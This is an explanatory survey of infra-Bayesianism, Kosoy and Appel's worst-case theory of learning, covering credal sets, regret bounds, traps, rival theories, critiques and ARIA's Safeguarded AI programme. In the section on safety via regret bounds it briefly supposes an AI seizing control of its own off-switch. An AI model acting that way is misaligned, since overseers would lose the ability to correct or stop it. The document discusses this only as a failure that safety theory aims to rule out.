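# How researchers judge infra-Bayesianism: tractability, legibility and relevance

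## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what is in dispute about it?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. A hypothesis in ordinary Bayesian theory is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, whereas in infra-Bayesianism it is a set of distributions. The agent rates each plan by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in August 2020, in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It is part of Kosoy's wider attempt to derive safe artificial intelligence from theorems about learning. Other researchers have questioned the value of its theorems and whether a computer could run its agents, and have asked why it is so hard to read.

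### Bayesian learning and the grain of truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of descriptions of the world it can consider, and a prior, which assigns each description a probability. After each observation, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one, which shifts probability away from hypotheses that predicted badly.

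This procedure comes with a guarantee if the true world is in the class and has a prior probability above zero. Learning theorists then say that the prior has a grain of truth and that the setting is realizable. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, which shows that in a realizable setting the learner's predictions come to match the real probabilities of events, provided that the learner sticks to one policy (a complete rule for choosing actions). Its beliefs about where other policies would have led can stay wrong forever.

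Without the grain of truth, the theorem no longer applies, and how badly the learner does depends on the case. Gelb gives the example of a learner who watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed unknown bias, all biases being equally likely. This learner follows Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the learner's estimate settles on one half, which is wrong but is the best approximation in its class. If they instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate never settles, even though the pattern is simple to state. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of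 that run the learner expects tails, and the next 64 flips are all heads.

A world is called nonrealizable if it matches none of the learner's hypotheses exactly, which is the normal case for an agent smaller than its surroundings. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two arguments for this. First, a learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the learner itself, and a world that contains the learner along with much else does not. Second, perfect self-prediction leads to a paradox, because an agent shown a perfect prediction of its own next action can do the opposite. Gelb calls this limit on self-modelling irreflexivity, and it also applies between agents. If one agent has a perfect model of another, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, since that would include a perfect model of itself.

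A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that computational complexity alone rules out realizability. The example was a class of two functions. One returns the size of the largest clique in a graph (the largest group of points all joined to one another), and the other returns the size of the largest independent set (the largest group with no joins at all). No known method computes either quickly on every large graph. Yet a learner who may choose the graphs can tell the two apart with one query, because on a graph of n points that are all joined to one another, the first returns n and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, because nobody could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it changes the argument, because the limits of any class that people can specify and learn then rule out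 realizability more than the difficulty of computing a single hypothesis does.

### Laws, credal sets and Murphy

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy illustrated the infra-Bayesian alternative with an infinite sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0 and the even-numbered bits may follow no rule that a computer could reproduce. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to every bit. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions on which the odd bits are certain to be 0, including some that make the even bits all 1, some that make them random and some that make them uncomputable. A learner who adopts this set makes predictions only about the odd bits. Averaging the distributions would not achieve this, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions for every bit. Kosoy said the problem with Bayesian agents is their "dogmatic belief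 that the world has low computational complexity".

Such a hypothesis is a law, which constrains some aspects of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the rest, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to it.

The bit sequence is a clear example of the aim, but it does not prove that Bayesian methods fail to achieve it. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, cites a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable Bayesian predictor that favours simple programs. The theorem shows that Solomonoff induction does learn that every second bit is fixed, whatever the other bits are. When Matolcsi wrote, it was an open question whether it also succeeds when those bits are only biased. Matolcsi objects that a good theory of learning should make such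 an elementary result obvious, whereas here it takes a hard theorem to prove.

The sets in question are credal sets, which means that they are closed and convex: any probabilistic mixture of two members is a member too, and so is any limit of members. The requirement costs nothing, as Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains, because filling out a set in this way never changes its worst case. Given a credal set K and a reward r that depends on the action a and on how things turn out, the agent follows the maximin rule:

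best action = the a that maximises [ min over P in K of E_P(r(a)) ]

Kosoy's worked example is the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour more when the ball is drawn from the first urn. No single prior produces this pattern, because the values of the red and black bets on any one urn must add up to $100. If the credal set for the second urn instead covers chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on that urn is worth $40 at worst, while each bet on the first urn is worth $50.

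Writers on the theory describe the minimum in this rule as the choice of an adversary, called Murphy, who picks the worst outcome that the law allows. Murphy need not correspond to anyone real, and in Kosoy's thesis he is only a mathematical way to represent caution about unquantified uncertainty.

Sometimes the opponent is real. Gelb imagines a predictor, Omega, that has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and chooses which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the bettor may decline. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, so every bet looks favourable to him. But the answers he plans to give are both right only a quarter of the time, and in the other three quarters Omega can ask a question he will get wrong. His average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian,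 leaves Omega's choice open in her credal set. For any way of betting, the set contains a distribution on which she loses money on average, while declining is worth zero on all of them, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption that his answers don't influence the truth, but that would give him a rather strange picture of the world.

An agent with a single law has nothing to learn. A learning agent holds a prior over many: the odd bits are all 0, the odd bits are all 1, they alternate, each bit is the opposite of the one before. For an agent that acts, a law assigns a credal set to each policy π, or in the simplest problems to each action. The agent then maximises

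value(π) = sum over laws h of [ weight(h) × min over P in h(π) of E_P(utility) ]

so that it averages between laws and assumes the worst within each one. If the real world satisfies one of the laws, the agent can discover this and exploit it, without ever having had a full description of the world.

### Regret, learnability and traps

The theory's guarantees are statements about regret: how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the same hypothesis. The simplest setting is the bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round the agent pulls one of several arms, sees an outcome and collects a reward. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define the value of a law h as the best reward per round that the agent could secure if it knew the law, and regret over T rounds as the shortfall from that:

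V(h) = max over arms x of [ min over P in h(x) of E_P(reward) ]

R(h, T) = T × V(h) − E(total reward over T rounds)

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round. The guaranteed expected rewards per round are 0.3 and 0.4, so V(h) = 0.4 and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 400. Suppose an agent spends 100 rounds on arm 1 and 900 on arm 2 while Murphy keeps both probabilities at their minimum. Its expected total reward is 30 + 360 = 390, so its regret is 10.

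The benchmark is modest. If arm 1's probability of reward happens to stay at 0.7 and arm 2's at 0.4, an agent that always chooses arm 2 has an expected total reward of 400 and zero regret, though arm 1 would have yielded 700. Aryal and colleagues defend staying with arm 2, arguing that whoever sets the probabilities might be baiting the agent. Kosoy's thesis describes the weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff for assuming less about the world.

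A regret bound is a proved upper limit B(T) on regret after T rounds, so that R(h, T) ≤ B(T) for every hypothesis h in the class. For ordinary bandits with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy's thesis quotes a bound for an algorithm called UCB, which always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. With two arms, the bound is 8√(2T ln T) + 6. This is about 3,440 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.34 a round, and about 42,060 after a million rounds, or 0.04 a round. Total regret may therefore keep growing while the average per round shrinks towards zero. The thesis also proves a bound that grows at the same rate, roughly the square root of T, for a class of infra-Bayesian bandits.

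A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each horizon T, makes R(h, T)/T go to zero for every h in the class. Some papers discount future rewards instead of fixing a horizon, but the idea is the same. Suppose the class consists of the law above and its mirror image, with the arms swapped. An agent can learn this class by mostly pulling the arm with the better average so far and trying the other arm less and less often. Under the first law, arm 2 will average at least 0.4 in the long run, so the agent will stay mostly on arm 1 only if arm 1 does at least as well, and will switch if arm 1's average falls. Murphy can therefore lure the agent to arm 1 only by giving it enough reward there. Matolcsi generalizes this argument to every class of infra-Bayesian bandits.

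Some classes are not learnable, usually because of a trap, an action whose harm can never be undone. Formally, a is a trap under h if W(h, a) < V(h), where W(h, a) is the best long-run average still achievable after a. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, pressing button A in the first round brings a reward of 1 in every round forever and pressing B brings 0 forever; in the other, the buttons are reversed. An agent that presses A with probability p has regret (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, and no policy can drive average regret to zero in both worlds. Infra-Bayesianism has the same problem, because an ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets have one member each. Matolcsi notes that the theory does not try to solve it.

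### Keeping earlier and later choices consistent

Credal sets alone are not enough once the agent makes observations, because the plan that was best at the outset can stop looking best. Appel and Kosoy show this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin falls tails; if the coin falls heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, so it judges each plan by its worst case. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.5 at worst, whereas matching the coin is worth 1 and 0.25, so 0.25 at worst. If the coin then falls heads, an agent that only conditions each environment on that observation finds that either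 word might earn 0, and becomes indifferent. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps, as an offset, what each environment would have contributed had the coin fallen tails, given that the agent would then have said "tails". The offset is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding it to half the reward for the heads outcome restores the original totals, so "tails" again has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25. In the formal theory, a belief becomes a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a probability distribution scaled by some factor and b is the offset. When the agent observes an event L, each pair becomes (m restricted to L, b + the expected value under m of everything outside L), and a final step rescales the whole set. These sets are called infradistributions, and they are the theory's general belief objects.

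Unlike in Bayes' rule, how an infra-Bayesian agent should update on an event depends on what it wants and on what it would have done had the event not occurred. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes this update rule as equivalent to one that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given in different mathematical language.

### Where the theory came from

Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had meant only to write up some scattered notes of Kosoy's on "incomplete models". The mathematics in the notes did not work, but Kosoy found a more general object that did, and the write-up became five months of joint work. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and did the writing. Sets of distributions and worst-case choice were already standard in the field of imprecise probability and in parts of economics.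 Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that the main novelty was connecting them with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

Infra-Bayesianism belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda, an older and broader research program that Kosoy first described in 2018. The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, with algorithms whose good behaviour people can prove. Kosoy's 2023 overview starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable world, and objects that it needs unlimited computing power, has no guarantee of doing well in any particular world, and can value only what it observes. Infra-Bayesianism is one of several proposed routes to guarantees in nonrealizable worlds, and Kosoy complains that readers often mistake it for the whole program. The argument for seeking proofs is that they narrow the question of whether an AI is safe to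 whether a model's assumptions hold. Kosoy grants that someone would still have to check those assumptions against the actual system.

### What the disagreements are about

People who call infra-Bayesianism tractable or intractable may mean different things. When Appel and Kosoy announced an "unusually tractable vein of research", they meant that it was mathematically tractable, with problems ready to work on and theorems coming. Computational tractability concerns whether a machine could run the resulting agent in a reasonable time. For bandit problems, Kosoy and Pathak distinguish statistical from computational efficiency. A problem has a statistically efficient learner if some strategy achieves regret that grows more slowly than T under every hypothesis, however long the strategy takes to compute. A computationally efficient learner must also run in time polynomial in T and in the length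 of the problem's description, and its regret must stay below a polynomial in that length times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero. Kosoy's 2024 thesis proved regret bounds but did not address running time. A polynomial-time learner for a special case followed in 2026.

The mathematical dispute is about how strong the proven results are. Matolcsi, who also wrote a longer critique, judges the general guarantees "pretty weak" but finds it plausible that the theory brings the goal closer. Supporters answer that no rival offers comparable guarantees. On computation, Matolcsi points out that the best policy for a prior over laws is usually intractable to compute, which is also true for ordinary Bayesian agents. Aryal and colleagues have built an infra-Bayesian agent that runs on small problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment.

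Legibility is a separate issue because a sound theory can still reach very few people. Appel and Kosoy warned their first readers of a "math textbook issue", meaning that the posts built up more new concepts than anyone could absorb in one sitting. They have since added a note that they no longer recommend the posts as an introduction, partly because the notation is obsolete, and they refer newcomers to Gelb instead. Researchers still disagree about whether the difficulty lies in the subject or in the presentation.

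One question about relevance is what theorems about agents that minimise over credal sets imply for trained neural networks, which nobody programs to do this. Kosoy's general answer is that every basic question about agency matters for safety. She argues that an AI lacking some basic feature of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI, and that an AI that has the feature without anyone understanding why is probably misaligned.

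The other question is whether the theory solves old problems about agency. Some of these belong to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Kosoy's extension for these problems, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses that describe the universe from outside. Others are Newcomb-like problems, in which what happens depends on a prediction of the agent's policy. Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves "at least a very large class" of these, but also named a variant, with transparent boxes, for which the basic theory gives the wrong answer.

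## Why do supporters say that nothing else offers comparable guarantees?

### From safety to a theory of learning

Kosoy's case for infra-Bayesianism starts from the claim, which she made in an interview with Will Petillo, that experiments alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe. Measurements may follow a steady trend and then change abruptly at a point nobody has reached yet, and without a theory researchers have no grounds for extrapolating past the data. Developers can often fix a fault after they see it, but not if the fault is a global catastrophe: "once everyone is dead, the trial is over." Kosoy compared the field to climate science without the physics, where researchers would have a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature but could argue forever about its cause.

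She instead wants a definition of an aligned agent that is precise enough to prove things about. Where proof is out of reach, she would accept well-supported conjectures like those cryptographers rely on. The theory has to be about learning because, in her view, learning makes up most of what people mean by thinking, and because an agent in the open world starts out ignorant of its surroundings.

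A regret bound concerns performance, so turning it into a claim about safety requires choosing the right objective, as Byrnes (2021) explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. In his deliberately silly example, the objective is "don't kill anyone", and an AI with proved low regret on that objective won't kill many people. A more serious example is Kosoy's earlier work on delegation. A human and an AI share one set of actions, such as keystrokes, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. Kosoy assumes that the human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the human could take, and it delegates less as it learns. Under these assumptions, she proved a regret bound for environments with traps, which most earlier bounds exclude.

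Byrnes is sceptical of relying on regret bounds for safety. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so a regret bound would indirectly rule that behaviour out. But he expects powerful AI systems to improve their models of the world by planning and reflecting, and thinks that things could go wrong during that process. Researchers would then have to rule out the bad behaviour before they could prove any bound. Kosoy has answered a related objection, that future systems may not be Bayesian at all. She says that a Bayesian regret bound is a standard to hold algorithms to, whatever they do internally, and that Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of each action in each state, already meets one. Her reply deals with that objection, but not with Byrnes's concern about what researchers would have to prove first.

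Supporters then argue that the standard bounds assume a realizable world. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* lists cases where this assumption fails and safety researchers most need a guarantee. An agent that modifies itself needs a model of itself, which cannot be perfect. The same is true of an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, and of one whose hardware other parts of the world can tamper with.

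Infra-Bayesianism replaces the assumption with a weaker one. Suppose that a class of laws is learnable and that the real environment satisfies a law h in the class. Then, with V(h) as before,

E(total reward over T rounds) / T ≥ V(h) − ε(T), where ε(T) goes to zero as T grows.

If the environment satisfies several of the laws, the inequality holds for each of them, so the agent does at least as well as the highest of these lower bounds. Supporters say that no other theory gives this guarantee for an agent that acts as well as predicts. How useful the guarantee is depends on V(h) and on which classes are learnable.

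### The rivals

The claim that nothing else offers comparable guarantees is too strong if taken literally, because older theories match or beat infra-Bayesianism on some problems. The claim is more plausible for agents that have to learn and whose actions have lasting effects.

Byrnes prefers approaches based on prediction markets, the best known of which is logical induction, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. In this theory, beliefs are prices in an imaginary market. The traders are programs, and each can bet on the questions it has information about and ignore the rest. For example, if every odd bit of a sequence is 0, one trader can buy shares in "the next odd bit is 0" whenever they cost less than their payout, and never bet on the even bits. The central guarantee is that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so the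 prices for the odd bits must approach certainty, even if no trader models the even bits. Byrnes likes the approach because he thinks it resembles the way the human neocortex builds its model of the world, whereas infra-Bayesianism might prove computationally intractable. He offered this view tentatively and wanted work on both to continue.

In replies that Byrnes printed in the post, Kosoy said she saw no reason to think infra-Bayesianism less tractable, since it has tractable algorithms in some simple special cases. She also said that a prediction market only forecasts, and that it is unclear how to apply one to an agent that acts. The difficulty is that a bet on what would happen if the agent pressed a button pays out only if the agent presses it, so the price can stay wrong forever if the agent never does.

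This second reply is now out of date, though. Kosoy herself said in her interview with Petillo that Caspar Oesterheld and Abram Demski had found guarantees for algorithms that make decisions using something like a prediction market. In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an action and estimates the reward. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose high estimates hold up. Market-like theories can therefore deal with action. But the guarantee applies only in the limit and doesn't bound regret after T rounds. Endless testing is also a bad idea where there are traps, though infra-Bayesian learners can't handle traps either.

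For simple bandits, the older theory of adversarial bandits gives the stronger guarantee. Before each round, an opponent sets the reward of each of the K arms to any value between 0 and 1. An algorithm called Exp3 picks arms at random and gradually favours those that have given high rewards. Its expected regret over T rounds, measured against the best single arm in hindsight, is at most 2√(TK ln K). In the earlier example, suppose arm 1 happens to yield rewards at a rate of 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is about 75, so Exp3's expected total reward is at least 625, compared with the infra-Bayesian benchmark of 400. Exp3 also meets that benchmark, up to the same error, because the comparison includes the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy herself has pointed to adversarial bandit algorithms as a way to learn a finite set of laws when time divides into episodes and nothing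 carries over between them.

Having no regret in the adversarial sense doesn't guarantee a good result when the learner's actions affect what happens later. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent cooperates at first and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. No other fixed choice would have earned more against the moves the opponent actually made, so the learner has no regret in this sense. Yet cooperating throughout would have earned 3 a round.

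An infra-Bayesian law can capture only the useful part of this pattern, which is that whenever the learner has cooperated, the opponent cooperates in the next round with a probability of at least 0.9. Steady cooperation gives the best guaranteed average under this law, 2.7, and an agent that learns the law must approach it. Bandit theorists have defined other kinds of regret for opponents with short memories, so the example shows a limit of the standard guarantee, not of bandit theory as a whole.

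Robust Markov decision processes do allow for lasting effects. A Markov decision process is a set of states, with probabilities for where each action leads. In the robust version, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie in certain sets, and works backwards from the end to find the policy with the best worst case. Choosing a policy this way is the infra-Bayesian rule applied to one law. But in its basic form the theory does not include learning. A robot that starts out knowing only that its wheels slip between 0 and 30% of the time will still plan for 30% after ten thousand steps without a slip.

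Others have also worked on the learning part. Kosoy points out that a regret bound for zero-sum games, published by Tian and colleagues in 2020, can be read as a bound for infra-Bayesian Markov decision processes. The learner in such a game aims for what it could secure against the strongest opponent, which is V(h) if the opponent is Murphy. So at least one guarantee of the kind supporters describe came from outside infra-Bayesianism. This counts against the claim that nothing else offers comparable guarantees, though it also suggests that the theory can express results from separate fields in a common language.

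Classical imprecise probability is the closest relative of infra-Bayesianism and has a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Kosoy sees the link to reinforcement learning as her main addition to it. When a reader suggested that the update rule had made the guarantees possible, she was not sure, and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. She is also unsure how much of the generality of infradistributions anyone needs, and some of her results on learning use belief objects even narrower than credal sets. The part of infra-Bayesianism that she considers new is therefore smaller than the part that takes up most of the early posts.

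Cole Wyeth reached similar mathematics from Solomonoff induction. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one, and mathematicians call the result a semimeasure. Suppose 0 gets a probability of 0.5 and 1 gets 0.3, which leaves 0.2 missing. A common reading is that the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth (2025), in *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, instead reads it as the share of programs that make no prediction. The semimeasure then represents a credal set in which the probability of 0 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. If the agent gets a reward of 1 when the bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, its worst-case expected reward is 0.3. The usual AIXI formula gives the same value when no reward is negative. A follow-up, *AIXI with general utility functions* (Wyeth, 2025),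 describes work with Marcus Hutter in which optimal agents follow a maximin rule.

These results concern which values a program can approximate, not regret, so they don't provide a competing guarantee. Wyeth also sees no obvious philosophical reason for the pessimism, and points out that the missing probability could instead be shared out in proportion, which would give 0.625 and 0.375. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction normalised in this way can learn to predict the regular bits in a partly adversarial sequence, while the version with the gap fails. This success for normalisation involves no worst-case reasoning, but it concerns only prediction. Wyeth suspects that his own approach is only an inferior substitute for logical induction.

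### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

One early reader of the theory was suspicious of choosing policies by their worst case. The reader wrote that their own worst case is having a stroke in the next few seconds and dying, but that they don't choose policies by how well those policies do in that event.

Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism does not work like this, because the agent takes the worst case only within each law and has a prior over many laws. One of these laws can cap the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that law and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable." The value formula supports her reply. Under a law that permits an immediate stroke, Murphy's best move is to cause one immediately, so the agent's plans for next week don't affect its value under that law, and the choice between them depends on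 the laws that limit the risk.

Another exchange shows how the prior makes an infra-Bayesian agent less pessimistic. A reader imagined a sequence in which some bits come from another agent, who seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. If the infra-Bayesian agent had complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits, it would never bet on them, which seems too cautious. The reply was that it would also have a hypothesis on which the bits are partly predictable, and would try a few bets and stop if it kept losing.

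Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let a law with a weight of only 1% give each of these bits at least a 60% chance of being 1, while a law with a weight of 99% leaves them entirely open. The agent can bet $1 at even odds up to 100,000 times, and its plan is to stop if it is ever $100 down. Under the first law it can expect to win about $20,000, since an early run of bad luck that large is vanishingly unlikely. Under the second it loses $100 at worst. The plan is worth

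0.01 × 20,000 − 0.99 × 100 = 101 dollars,

so the agent bets. If it could make only one bet, the value would be 0.01 × 0.2 − 0.99 × 1, a loss of about 99 cents, and it would decline. Kosoy's reply is therefore convincing where an agent can try things cheaply and often. In a one-off decision a law with a large weight and few constraints can still make the agent very cautious.

The reader with the stroke example also argued that if the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses, the agent knows the real worst case no better than the real average. Kosoy answered that the two approaches need different assumptions. The Bayesian average needs the whole universe to be simple and easy to compute, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent needs it only to have some simple, easily computed properties that the agent can exploit. This condition is much weaker, but an agent whose laws are all false still has no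 guarantee. Kosoy has also explained why the rule takes the minimum and not the maximum. If a law is true, a plan will on average do at least as well as its worst case under that law, whereas the best case gives no such guarantee.

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about how AI systems might learn human values, accepts some pessimism but would limit it. An agent can't optimise what it doesn't understand, so those parts of the outcome will usually be worse than they could have been, but chance brings good luck as well as bad. Dearnaley thinks of Murphy as a stand-in for entropy, which tends to move the world towards a state that people value little. He objects that some states are worse than that, and disorder would improve them, whereas Murphy by definition never helps. For example, a minefield left after a war is worse than a blasted wasteland, and a student who scores below 20% on a quiz with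 five options per question would do better by guessing.

In the quiz, the maximin rule recommends guessing at random if the law leaves the correct answers open but includes a fair die that is independent of them. Guessing then secures 20% whatever Murphy does, while any fixed set of answers might secure nothing. The minefield is harder because the benefit there comes from what usually happens when people disturb things, and an agent can count on that only if one of its laws includes it. Dearnaley says that Murphy must be subject to laws that he has not discovered and perhaps never will. Infra-Bayesian agents get no credit for laws they cannot discover, in exchange for a guarantee that holds without those laws.

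### Who else has used it

The most prominent outside use of infra-Bayesianism is in David Dalrymple's (davidad's) work. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) describes his proposal to have AI systems close to human level help build a huge formal model of the world, train a policy inside it, and prove that the policy avoids catastrophe. No single model would be reliable enough, so the plan called for sets of models and worst-case values over them. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a market crash. A standard model of prices cannot assign the crash a probability, but an infra-Bayesian model can include it without one. They add that this does not help with dangers nobody has thought of.

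They also knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation and were unsure whether anyone could train a model on one. The roadmap for 2023 included a toy infra-Bayesian "Super Mario", followed by models of electricity grids. A commenter who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. Reviewing *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* later, one of its two authors called the lack of prototyping "concerning" and still wished for something like the Mario game.

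By then Dalrymple was directing a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a modelling language that handles both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, and names three existing constructions that might serve. One is Kosoy and Appel's "homogeneous ultracontribution", a closed convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one. Another, by the computer scientists Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, has much the same structure, and Dalrymple credits Kosoy and Appel with discovering theirs independently and for reasons of AI safety alone. Two groups with different aims arrived at nearly the same object, which counts in the theory's favour but also means that ARIA could get the modelling language it wanted without infra-Bayesianism.

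ARIA has since dropped the programme's machine-learning part and broadened its work on mathematical tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop abilities that would soon arrive anyway. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, says that the change moved £18 million and that international agreement on the original scheme had become less likely. Her version of the programme still aims to handle "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" and mentions imprecise probabilistic models, but cites no infra-Bayesian work. None of the stated reasons concerns infra-Bayesianism, so the change does not reflect a judgement of the theory. The programme also did not test the theory's learning guarantees.

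Researchers who study how to build large models out of small ones have taken up the same basic idea. Lynch (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, treats "infrabayesianism" and "imprecise probability" as two names for reasoning with sets of distributions. In such work, the order of steps can matter when it shouldn't, a difficulty that Dalrymple's programme also raised. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and Murphy picks heads or tails. If Murphy picks first, the two match with probability exactly one half. If the coin comes first, he can match it always or never, so the probability may be anything from 0 to 1, even though neither step refers to the other. Liell-Cock and Staton (2025), in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, solve this by naming each unexplained choice, and prove that their method gives tighter bounds on the uncertainty than the earlier method.

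## How strong are the guarantees proved so far?

### Low regret and bad habits

A regret bound covers only the hypotheses in an agent's class. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi examined whether an agent with low regret on all those hypotheses must also behave sensibly in a simple world that matches none of them. In ordinary learning theory, such an agent can fail to behave sensibly in that world.

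In Matolcsi's first example, the agent chooses on each turn between X, which has a loss of 0, and Y, which has a loss of 1. It then sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its losses, so it should always choose X. Its hypothesis class contains only ordinary bandits, in which the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the current action. Suppose its policy is to choose Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to X once they break the pattern. If the observations behave like tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of times it chooses Y is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. With a biased coin, the expected number is at most about 2.2. The policy therefore has almost no regret on any hypothesis in the class, but it chooses Y forever in a world where the observations alternate. Adding a little noise to the observations would not fix this, because a looser version of the policy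 can allow about √n exceptions among n observations.

Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is unclear why anyone would end up with an agent that has this habit. But the theory is supposed to provide guarantees, and this guarantee does not rule out the habit.

Enlarging the class leaves the same problem on other sequences. Suppose the agent also considers every machine with finitely many hidden states that can get from any state to any other. A two-state machine produces the alternating sequence, so an agent with low regret can no longer habitually choose Y there. But it can still do so on a sequence where the observation is 1 on square-free turns and 0 on all others. A number is square-free if no square above 1 divides it, so 6 and 10 qualify but 8 and 9 do not. Every machine in the class gives this sequence a vanishing probability, so habitually choosing Y there adds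 almost nothing to regret. Yet the sequence has a short description, and a real environment might well produce it.

An agent that follows the best policy for its prior, and not just any policy with low regret, does somewhat better. If it is certain that its actions cannot affect what it sees, and gives every finite sequence some probability, it never chooses Y. But suppose it thinks that its actions might matter, and that each 1 it sees now costs 10. The observations start to spell out a message in Morse code: choose Y until turn 1,000, and 1,000 turns of 0 will follow. The promise turns out to be false, and a new message makes a bigger one. Some priors give a lot of weight to worlds that keep such promises and hardly any to other worlds that send messages. In Matolcsi's calculation, an agent with such a prior compares a cost of 1 at turn t with an even chance of saving 10 at turn 10t. With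 a discount factor γ per turn, it complies as long as

5 × γ^(9t) > 1, or roughly t < ln 5 / (9(1 − γ)).

Its effective lifespan is 1/(1 − γ) turns, so it wastes about 18% of its life on false promises.

A more natural prior may prevent this. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's theorem implies that normalised Solomonoff induction will learn that every second bit is 0, even if the other bits contain misleading messages. But Matolcsi did not know whether an agent that uses a similar prior to choose actions, not just to predict, would learn to choose X.

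### What laws add

Replacing exact environments with laws does not by itself remove the bad habit. Suppose again that each 1 costs 10, and that the laws keep the chance of a 1 between a and b whichever action the agent takes. The habit then adds almost nothing to the agent's regret. If b is below 0.99, Murphy cannot keep the alternating pattern going for long. Each further pair of observations fits the pattern with a probability of at most 0.99, so the expected number of times the agent chooses Y is at most 200. If b is 0.99 or more, Murphy can keep the pattern going but has no reason to, because it costs the agent an average of 6 per step (5 for the observations and 1 for choosing Y), whereas showing a 1 as often as possible costs it at least 9.9. If the bounds can also differ between the two actions, the agent has to try X occasionally but can otherwise keep the habit.

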